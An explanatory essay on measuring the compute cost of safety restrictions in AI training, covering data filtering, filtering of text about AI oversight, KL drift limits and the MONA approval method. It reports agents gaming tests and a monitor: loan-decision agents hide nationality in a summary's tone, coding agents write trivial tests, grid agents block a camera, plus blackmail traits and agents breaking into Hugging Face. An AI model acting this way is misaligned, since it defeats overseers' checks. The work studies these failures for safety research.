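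The result also depends on which rival the developer chooses for comparison. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that is still growing, tracks each company's best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A restricted recipe that improved at a steady rate would therefore have started to fall behind OpenAI about a year before it started to fall behind Anthropic.

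### An older reference and a newer one

The same restricted recipe can have a finite multiple against an older curve and none against a newer one. For example, the hypothetical recipe with a gap of 0.10 has a ceiling at a loss of 1.79. The table compares this recipe, unchanged, with newer unrestricted recipes that need 3, 10 and 20 times less compute than the original unrestricted recipe to reach any given loss. The newer recipes all keep the original's ceiling of 1.69, and every training run uses 10^25 FLOP.

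| Unrestricted recipe | Unrestricted loss | Extra-compute multiple | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.845 | 860 | 26 |
| 3 times as efficient | 1.821 | 37,000 | 77 |
| 10 times as efficient | 1.799 | 150 million | 260 |
| 20 times as efficient | 1.788 | none | 510 |

The slowdown rises in proportion to the efficiency of the unrestricted recipe, so a developer can update an old slowdown by multiplying it by the improvement in efficiency since then. The extra-compute multiple can't be updated this way. A 20-fold improvement takes it from 860 to undefined, because the unrestricted model's loss is then below 1.79.

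*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, quotes three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given level of performance takes to halve, ranging from 6 to 8 months. At those rates, a 20-fold improvement takes only two to three years. The LSTM results are a reason for caution about these rates, since some of the measured progress may come from rising compute and would not appear against a newer reference.

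An outdated reference curve can also hide a penalty. Suppose recipes become three times more efficient in a year, and the restricted recipe benefits equally. If a developer compares this year's restricted model with last year's unrestricted curve, a restriction with a true slowdown of 2 will appear to have a slowdown of two-thirds, so it will seem to save compute.

Even with the older curve as the reference, the figure depends on the scale at which it is measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is about 3.3. If the company instead runs the 2026 recipe with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match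 it, so the gain is 2.5. The larger figure includes a benefit that appears only at the larger scale. Likewise, if a developer measures the compute multiple for a restriction each year at that year's budget, a rise could reflect the larger budget, better unrestricted methods or both.

### The acceleration of 2026

A frontier can move abruptly, as OpenAI's data show. OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or average loss, of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation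 METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose a restricted recipe's ceiling on this code is 0.05 better than the loss of OpenAI's best current model. OpenAI would take more than two years to reach that ceiling at the earlier pace, but less than four months at the 2026 pace. After that, no amount of compute would bring the restricted recipe level with OpenAI's best model. A multiple measured against this frontier could therefore be out of date before the restricted model finished training.

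The record has no compute figures, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better recipes. If a company keeps the same recipe and increases compute by a constant factor each year, a power law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly. The acceleration therefore suggests that compute grew much faster than before, that the recipe improved, or both. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that both happened. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and caught up on the compute it could have been using.

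If OpenAI had only used more compute, its curve would not have moved, and a slowdown measured against that curve would still be correct at the same level of compute. If OpenAI had improved its recipe, the slowdown measured against the old curve would be too small. The extra compute needed to match OpenAI's best model rises in either case, because the target loss is lower.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for the change. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. A switch to longer tokens would tend to raise the loss per token, so it could have hidden some progress before 2026, but it would not explain the drop that year.

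Other measures don't show the same acceleration, which is a more serious difficulty. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and a similar index, the MCI, have no matching break in their trends. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A restricted recipe could therefore no longer have a multiple on loss but still have one on a capability index.

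Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that had much more reinforcement learning. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. A developer could lose all 22 of those points to a restriction on reinforcement learning, and the slowdown measured on pretraining loss would still be exactly 1.

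Pachocki published the record partly to encourage companies to agree on common limits. Kaplan describes a proposal in which each company would commit not to go past a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a milestone. While such a limit held, a restricted recipe that could reach a loss below the limit would need only a finite multiple of compute to match the frontier's loss. The frontier could still move in other ways. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods.

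### Compensating and equivalent variation

Economists face a similar choice of reference when they measure how much a price rise hurts a household. The compensating variation (CV) is the extra money the household would need, at the new prices, to be as well off as before. The equivalent variation (EV) is the loss of money, at the old prices, that would hurt the household as much as the price rise does.

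For a training restriction, compute takes the place of money and the restriction takes the place of the price rise. The extra-compute multiple then corresponds to the compensating variation, and the slowdown to the equivalent variation. For a training run of compute C, with CV and EV in FLOP,

extra-compute multiple = 1 + CV/C

compute slowdown = 1 / (1 − EV/C)

In the hypothetical example with a gap of 0.10, the multiples at 10^24 FLOP are 51 and 11, so the compensating variation is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the equivalent variation is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

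The parallel helps to explain why only one direction of the comparison can lack a finite answer. A household cannot lose more money than it has, so the equivalent variation can never exceed its budget. The compensating variation has no such limit, and it is infinite when the household loses something that no amount of money can replace. Beyond its crossover compute, a restricted recipe has likewise lost something that no amount of compute can replace, but the equivalent variation is still less than C.

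Parallel curves correspond to a household that divides its budget between goods in the same proportions whatever its income. For that household, a price rise multiplies the cost of every standard of living by the same factor. Similarly, when the curves are parallel, the extra-compute multiple is the same at every performance level and equals the slowdown.

But the household's own preferences determine how well off it is, while researchers choose the performance measure for a model and could choose one that misses the lost ability. The old prices are also fixed, whereas the unrestricted curve keeps improving after the developer adopts the restriction. And an economist would count benefits as well as losses. If a fuel tax raises prices but also cleans the air, the household needs less compensation. The compute multiple leaves out any improvement in safety, so it corresponds to compensation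 for the higher prices alone.

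## Restrictions that withhold training data

When a developer removes a subject from the training data, extra compute may be unable to make up for the loss. Several groups have measured the effect by training models from scratch on filtered text.

### How removing data removes a capability

A language model learns a subject through many small adjustments to its parameters, each of which slightly raises the probability it gives to a token in the training text. When a sentence names the standard treatment for a disease, the adjustments strengthen the link between the two, and after enough such sentences the model can answer a question about the treatment. If the developer deletes those sentences, no adjustment favours the right treatment over a wrong one. *DETER* (2026), a later study that uses filtering as its main baseline, describes this as removing the training signal altogether.

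Extra compute adds more corrections, but only from the text that is left. The model's loss on medical text can still fall, because medical writing shares its grammar and much of its vocabulary with other writing, and because a biology textbook supports some medical conclusions. But the model can't infer arbitrary facts, such as the brand name of a drug, from general knowledge. Whether the loss levels off higher than it would without the restriction therefore depends on how much of the subject the model can infer from the remaining text.

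Models can learn a surprising amount about withheld subjects from the remaining text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites more recent evidence that models can infer general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. It lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless text in this way.

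### Removing medical text

The 7,000-fold slowdown cited earlier comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The knowledge they wanted to keep included biology, which is close enough to medicine that an imprecise filter would damage it.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on a collection of educational web pages, and compared an unfiltered series with three kinds of filtering:

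- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking keeps the page but skips the correction on each medical token. The model still sees those tokens as context for the rest.
- Token removal also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Filtering individual tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents because most pages mix subjects. Only about 23 percent of the pages had no medical tokens, so a document filter leaves much medical text behind. It also removes much harmless text, since about half of the tokens on the pages it labelled as medical were about something else. In a comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in medicine.

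At the largest model size, token removal produced a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models scored at chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but neither method noticeably lowered them in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

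On open-ended health questions, the token-filtered models were about a tenth or a twentieth as likely as the unfiltered model to answer correctly, depending on which reported figure is used. One filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. On ordinary instructions with no medical content, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

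Filtering was about a tenth as effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40 percent of the way through training rather than at the beginning.

### How the 7,000-fold figure was calculated

On medical text, unfiltered training matched the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal using less than a 7,000th as much compute. Rathi and Radford read this figure off the unfiltered models' curve, which they drew by joining the measured points with straight lines on logarithmic axes.

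A 7,000th of the largest run's compute is probably less than any of the unfiltered models used. The training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute rises with the square of the number of parameters. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, therefore used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, with 61 million. A 7,000th of the largest run is about an eighth of the smallest one, which would train a model with about 22 million parameters.

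Rathi and Radford do not state in their methods appendix whether the curve goes down that far. They list settings for a model with 13 million parameters, which would be small enough, but they describe using a model of that size only as a classifier. If the unfiltered series starts at 61 million parameters, the 7,000-fold figure comes from extending the line beyond the data. This would tend to overstate the slowdown, because a loss curve with a ceiling gets steeper towards low compute on these axes. Even so, the true figure would be at least 890, since the filtered model did worse than the smallest unfiltered one. The 30-fold figure for document filtering avoids this problem because it falls well inside the measured range.

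The 7,000 figure is also a slowdown, so it doesn't measure how much extra compute the filtered recipe would need to catch up. Rathi and Radford interpret their result as a smaller scaling exponent on medical text, which would mean the filtered recipe eventually catches up. When both curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes, the extra-compute multiple is the slowdown raised to the ratio of the two exponents. For example, if filtering made the exponent a fifth smaller, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to an extra-compute multiple of about 64,000.

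But the power law they use has no term for an irreducible loss, so it cannot represent a ceiling. A filtered recipe that was levelling off would also appear to have a smaller exponent over a limited range of compute. Their result therefore fits both a capability that returns very slowly and one that never fully returns.

They also warn that the trend could reverse, with filtering becoming less effective at large scale, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few passages the filter misses. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters. Their experiments give some reason for concern, because even a small increase in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective. They could compensate with a more aggressive filter, but with some loss of performance on everything else.

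In biology, by contrast, the evidence so far suggests that the damage from withholding data grows with model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Performance on viral proteins suffered more as the models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, while performance on other proteins was largely intact. Frontier language models are far larger and learn more from each example, so the trend could still reverse at their scale.

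### Removing biology with selective gradient masking

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that depends on them less, called selective gradient masking. It keeps the unwanted text but confines what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can delete:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain. In their main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately.
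2. When the text has a forget-domain label, let the training algorithm adjust only the reserved part.
3. On a sample of other text, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

The method still works when some labels are missing because the model has already begun to store the subject in the reserved part, and what it learns from unlabelled text on that subject mostly ends up there too. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

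For the main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives their results as compute slowdowns.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
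|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.91 | 1.08 | 20 |
| Strict filter | 0.87 | 3.0 | 25 |
| Selective gradient masking | 1.05 | 1.6 | 100 |

Selective gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by only 5 or 6 percent (Shilov and colleagues give both figures), but it slowed the learning of biology by a factor of about 100. That factor is rough because it comes from a penalty rounded to 99 percent, which could correspond to anything from 67 to 200, and because it is extrapolated below the smallest unfiltered model they trained.

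The filters have slowdowns below 1 on general knowledge, which means they helped. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more general text. A developer would get this benefit only with enough other text to replace what the filters removed.

The middle column probably matters most to a developer. None of the methods was meant to remove medicine or chemistry, but all of them did some damage there, and the strict filter tripled the compute needed. Even the weak filter, which left those articles in, had a slowdown of 1.08, because knowing biology helps a model predict medical text. A restriction can therefore add almost no compute for general knowledge but much more for subjects close to the forget domain.

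### How an average hides the loss

Take the hypothetical unrestricted curve with a ceiling of 1.69, and suppose that a restriction permanently raises the loss by 1 nat (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) on a domain that makes up 1 percent of all tokens. Loss on other text is unchanged. On the affected domain, the model gives the correct next token only about 37 percent of the probability it would otherwise have had.

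The average loss rises by just 0.01. At 10^24 FLOP, the unrestricted model is 0.2205 above its ceiling, so the extra-compute multiple is

(0.2205 / 0.2105)^6.5 ≈ 1.35

The developer might well agree to use 35 percent more compute, which would bring the restricted model's average loss down to that of the original unrestricted model. The two models would still have different abilities. The extra compute would make the restricted model's loss 0.01 lower than the original's on the other 99 percent of text but leave it 0.99 higher on the withheld domain.

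The same restriction has a much larger effect when measured on the domain alone. If the domain follows the same curve as other text, the crossover compute is only 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so at 10^24 FLOP no amount of extra compute can make up for the restriction. The slowdown is a factor of about 68,000, compared with 1.33 when measured on the average.

Damage to an even rarer domain is harder to notice. If the domain made up 0.1 percent of tokens, the same damage would raise the average by 0.001, and the extra-compute multiple would be 1.03. A developer could easily mistake that for an error in the fitted curve.

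The remedy is to test each domain separately, as Shilov and colleagues did with their three sets of articles. They also checked that the higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens, since a few extremely bad predictions could have produced the same average. But the developer has to know which domains to test. If the filter removes a harmless subject by mistake, no separate test covers it, and its loss is averaged with that of the rest of the retain domain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists such unintended effects among its open questions.

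### Removing text about AI oversight

*What training data should developers filter to reduce risk from misaligned AI?* (Westover, 2025), a post for the research group Redwood Research, makes a narrow version of the proposal to remove text about AI testing and oversight. Rathi and Radford cite the post alongside two examples of such text, descriptions of honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and descriptions of methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They expect their results on medicine to carry over to such text but did not test this.

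Such filtering has become more pressing as models have begun to reason about their own training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a common reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens different behaviours. Cam, who works at the safety group Geodesic Research, proposes filtering out information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms. Cam hopes that a model without this knowledge would gain less from reasoning about the test instead of the task. Cam is confident that filtering would help somewhat, but acknowledges that the argument relies heavily on intuition and that experiments are still under way.

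New material of this kind keeps appearing. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators published detailed accounts of what the agents had done. Kyle O'Brien, also of Geodesic, notes that future models will learn from those accounts unless developers filter them out, though he is unsure how much the accounts would help a misaligned model.

There is some direct evidence that the filtering removes the knowledge it targets. O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover trained language models from scratch with and without information relevant to subverting oversight. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning, the same pattern as with medicine and biology. However, less knowledge of subversion does not by itself show that a model would scheme less.

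As part of the work on *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers removed almost all discussion of AI from the training data of a model with about 7 billion parameters. According to O'Brien, who took part, this modestly improved the model's behaviour in a simple evaluation. Adding text about well-behaved AI helped far more, so the researchers did not make filtering a central recommendation.

Filtering may also be better at removing knowledge than at removing tendencies. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits, such as a willingness to blackmail in an artificial test scenario, at a later stage of training. In this stage, a model learns from example answers written by another model, its teacher. Dropping some small sets of examples did not remove the trait, but having a different teacher write the answers in those sets did. Something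 in the remaining examples apparently still carried the trait, but Engels and Nanda could not identify what. A scheming tendency could similarly survive the removal of every text that describes it.

How much capability the developer loses depends on how broad the filter is. Removing the details of particular tests would probably do little harm, but a model trained without any discussion of misalignment would be less able to help with alignment research or advise policymakers on AI risks. Leike was willing to accept an unusually high alignment tax on systems that do alignment research, but more training compute would not supply knowledge that the training data lacked. A model that had never read about reward hacking might also be worse at recognising it in its own behaviour.

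The developer may lose some control over the model too. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. But models with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing branches of medicine such as neurology and infectious disease. If the same applies to text about oversight, a filtered model might learn to avoid the whole subject but struggle to tell legitimate safety research from an attempt at sabotage.

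### What restores a removed capability

A model can regain a removed capability if it gets the missing information, for example through further training on the removed subject. Shilov and colleagues trained their strictly filtered model further on equal amounts of biology and other text. It matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology after about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training data. Including the other text, this added about 5 percent to the original training run. The 25-fold slowdown on biology is therefore a poor measure of what it takes to reverse the filtering, because it applies only if the developer keeps withholding the text.

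For openly released models, easy recovery is a weakness, since anyone with suitable data can retrain them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering the training data holds up against such retraining. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after removing about 8 to 9 percent of the documents to keep out potentially dangerous biology. Running the more selective of their filters took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. That is only about 0.05 percent of the original training tokens, so retraining on more text might succeed.

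Later work suggests that the protection can be weak in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models' performance on viral proteins by training the models on the removed families. The cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model. *DETER* examines whether developers could use the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain, instead of leaving it out. It also cites evidence that such safeguards can be substantially less durable than reported when tested with stronger retraining methods.

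The other way to restore a capability is to supply the information when the model is in use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question, because filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and reason about them. Training the models to disrupt their own processing of the subject made them worse at using the summaries, but this protection failed when the researchers also retrained the models on the subject.

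A developer who has removed something useful can restore access to it fairly inexpensively. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a database of restricted knowledge for trusted users only. With selective gradient masking, the developer can also keep a copy of the model from before the deletion. In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, that copy was poor at biology, with a slowdown factor of nearly 7. A looser version of the method reduced this to 1.4, but the slowdown factor after deletion was then only about 8.

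Web access also weakens the case for removing text about oversight from training data. An AI agent could look up how developers test and monitor models like it, and would probably understand what it found despite the filtering. Filtering would then protect against scheming only while the developer also controlled what the agent could read.

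## Restrictions on what training rewards

A restriction on reward is harder to repair than a filter on training text. A developer who has filtered out too much text can train the model on it later, but a model trained under a restriction on reward may already have the relevant knowledge and just not be trained to use it in the best way. These restrictions mostly concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The clearest measurements of ceilings in this kind of training come from ordinary engineering choices, not from safety restrictions.

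### Measured ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) comparing recipes. Most of their runs trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted every run with the curve

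R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the pass rate that the curve approaches, which is the recipe's ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A smaller C_mid brings a recipe close to its ceiling sooner but doesn't change the ceiling. At high compute, the formula reduces to A minus a term that shrinks as a power of compute. Pretraining loss curves have the same shape, so the compute multiple fails in the same way and is undefined for any pass rate above a recipe's A.

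Researchers dispute whether such curves really flatten. Khatri and colleagues did find that a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the results up to 100,000, which approached a ceiling of 0.645. That ceiling holds for one model and one set of training problems, since the extra compute only added more passes over the same problems.

Several choices changed mainly the efficiency of training. These included how the algorithm averages errors over long and short answers, how it rescales rewards, and how many attempts it makes at each problem. Other changes moved the ceiling:

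| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A much larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The precision fix addressed rounding differences between the program that generates the model's answers and the one that updates the model. The two computed slightly different probabilities for each token, and the training algorithm uses the ratio of those probabilities, so the differences distorted its updates. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling by nine percentage points.

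None of these changes is a safety restriction, but they show that a detail with no obvious connection to a model's abilities can lower its ceiling, so a restriction could do the same by accident. The effect can also depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, the ceilings differed by no more than about 0.02, which is their margin of error. Without the precision fix, the 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well. The ceiling that researchers measure for a new restriction may therefore result from combining it with an old recipe, and may disappear when they change another part of that recipe.

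### Recipes whose curves cross

The limit on answer length shows how misleading a multiple can be at low compute. The table treats the 14,000-token limit as a restriction and the 32,000-token recipe as unrestricted. It uses constants from the fits by Khatri and colleagues, in which C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours with the short limit and 11,272 with the long one, and B is about 1.9 for both. It also assumes, for illustration, that both recipes start from a pass rate of 0.30.

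| GPU-hours | Pass rate, short limit | Pass rate, long limit | Extra-compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.589 | 0.453 | 0.25 |
| 20,000 | 0.604 | 0.558 | 0.29 |
| 30,000 | 0.607 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 35,000 | 0.608 | 0.609 | 1.3 |
| 40,000 | 0.608 | 0.616 | none |

At 20,000 GPU-hours, the short limit appears to save about 70 percent of the compute. At about 36,000 GPU-hours, the long-answer recipe passes the short-answer recipe's ceiling of 0.610. Beyond that point the compute multiple is undefined, because no amount of extra compute would let the short-answer recipe match the long-answer one.

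The exact crossover is uncertain. It would be at about 41,000 GPU-hours with a starting pass rate of 0.20, but the two ceilings differ by only 0.035, which isn't much more than the margin of error. Khatri and colleagues did observe the long-answer run overtake the short one, though. They advise developers to choose the recipe with the higher ceiling (A) first and then consider efficiency. The same advice applies to a safety restriction, where an estimate of the ceiling is more useful than a compute multiple from a small run.

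### A limit on drift from the starting model

A developer may want a model trained with reinforcement learning to stay close to the starting model, whose behaviour is already familiar. Developers usually measure this closeness with KL divergence, and a limit on that divergence sets a calculable upper bound on performance.

Take a problem that the starting model solves with probability p and the trained model solves with probability q. Let κ be the largest KL divergence that the developer allows between the two models' distributions over complete answers. Now sort all possible answers into two groups, correct and incorrect. Merging outcomes into groups can never increase a KL divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality, so the divergence between the two success rates is also at most κ:

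q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models with their own best answers, uses the same inequality to show how far a model must move to reach a given success rate. Read the other way, it gives the highest success rate for a given amount of movement, since the left side grows as q rises above p. A model can reach that rate exactly by making every correct answer more likely by one common factor and every incorrect answer less likely by another. With κ = 1 nat, the ceilings are as follows:

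| Starting success rate | Highest success rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 22.1% |
| 1% | 35.7% |
| 5% | 55.6% |
| 10% | 68.9% |
| 37% or more | 100% |

The ceiling depends only on p and κ, so more reinforcement learning cannot raise it, but a better starting model can. If more pretraining doubles the starting success rate p from 5 to 10 percent, the ceiling rises by 13 percentage points, and once p reaches e^(−κ), about 37 percent here, the ceiling disappears. Extra compute may therefore recover the loss if the developer uses it for pretraining, though no amount helps in the restricted stage. A developer who reports a multiple for this restriction needs to say which stage the compute goes into.

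Loosening the limit can also remove the ceiling. With a starting success rate of 5 percent, this takes a κ of ln 20, or about 3 nats. A developer could get a similar effect by training in two rounds under the original limit and measuring the second round's drift from the model produced by the first. The first round can reach a success rate of 55.6 percent, which is high enough that the second has no ceiling. But the final model may be much further from the original than the developer meant to allow.

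Many recipes use a penalty instead of a hard limit. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each nat of divergence subtracts β, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). A starting success rate of 5 percent can then rise to about 60 percent when β is 0.3 and to 99.9 percent when β is 0.1, so a light penalty limits success in principle but hardly does in practice.

These calculations assume that the reward is accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that when a learned reward model stands in for human judgement, true performance rises and then falls as the model being trained moves away from its starting point. A drift limit beyond the peak therefore sacrifices no useful performance, because moving further would only make the model worse. In the same experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve true performance at a given distance,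 which suggests that it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

There is little direct evidence of how a drift limit changes the ceiling of a modern reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues started from a basic recipe with no KL penalty, but they did vary a related setting, which limits how much a single update can raise a token's probability. Loosening this limit raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. The setting limits the size of each step rather than the total drift, so the result shows only that restrictions on movement can change where training levels off.

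The table also gives reason to doubt the safety benefit, because it applies to harmful behaviour as well. With a limit of 1 nat, a strategy that the starting model uses once in a million attempts can grow to almost one in ten. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the allowed probability falls very slowly as the behaviour gets rarer, in proportion to 1/ln(1/p), where p is the starting model's probability of the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also object that the distance from the starting model has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that a developer who can't detect reward hacking has no good way to choose the strength of the limit.

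### Approval over short horizons

Farquhar and colleagues compared their approval method, MONA, with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two with a language model, both methods used the same rewards, but MONA did not let later rewards influence earlier steps.

The loan environment shows a ceiling on reward most clearly. An agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

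The MONA agents' scores levelled off at about 0.4. Agents with ordinary training scored higher by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. No amount of extra training compute would raise the MONA agents' scores above that level, but the higher scores came from behaviour the developer wanted to prevent.

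In the programming environment, whether MONA has a penalty depends on whether the developer measures performance by the training reward or by a separate set of good tests. The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing them. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agents earned less training reward than ordinary agents but scored higher on the separate tests.

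The third environment, Camera Dropbox, requires more foresight from the overseer than the first two, and researchers can vary how much the overseer has. An agent on a 4×4 grid with two boxes should push one of them into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in both. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of every position under the intended strategy, added random noise, and used the result as the overseer's approval. Agents that optimised only one step behaved as intended less consistently as the noise increased. Optimising over several steps compensated for the noise, but optimising over too many led agents to block the camera again.

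The overseer's foresight therefore limits how well the agent can perform, at least when the agent looks only one step ahead. Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues make this more precise. If the approval equals the true future value of each step under the best possible strategy, MONA finds that strategy and has no penalty. If the approval equals the value under some expert's strategy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it can take an action that the expert would not have thought of but rates highly.

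The overseer needs to rank actions correctly but doesn't need to forecast their values accurately. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this, showing that step-by-step rewards lead to the best final outcomes as long as they always rank the best action above every worse one. If they rank a worse action above the best one, the agent that maximises them is worse than the best possible agent, and further training only brings it closer to the wrong choice. An overseer who mistook AlphaGo's famous move for a blunder would make this kind of ranking error.

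In practice the overseer would probably be another model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the calculated approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended behaviour and cheating:

| Training method | Intended behaviour | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0% |

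The drop from 99.9 to 11.9 percent is not a fair test of whether the learned overseer puts a low ceiling on the score. The first two rows come from the original project, which trained for about a million steps, while the run with the learned overseer had 1,536. Most of Heath's configurations also had only one run each. Heath attributes the result to too little training, and warns that the absence of cheating may mean only that the agent had not learned to do anything well. Longer runs with the same overseer would show whether the score levels off.

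A developer can raise the performance ceiling by improving the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its plan, commissioning research into the consequences, or using a prediction market. Judging a plan is easier than making one, so an overseer can approve steps it would not have found. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that overseers might be able to give good approval feedback even to superhuman systems, but says that short-horizon training reduces performance.

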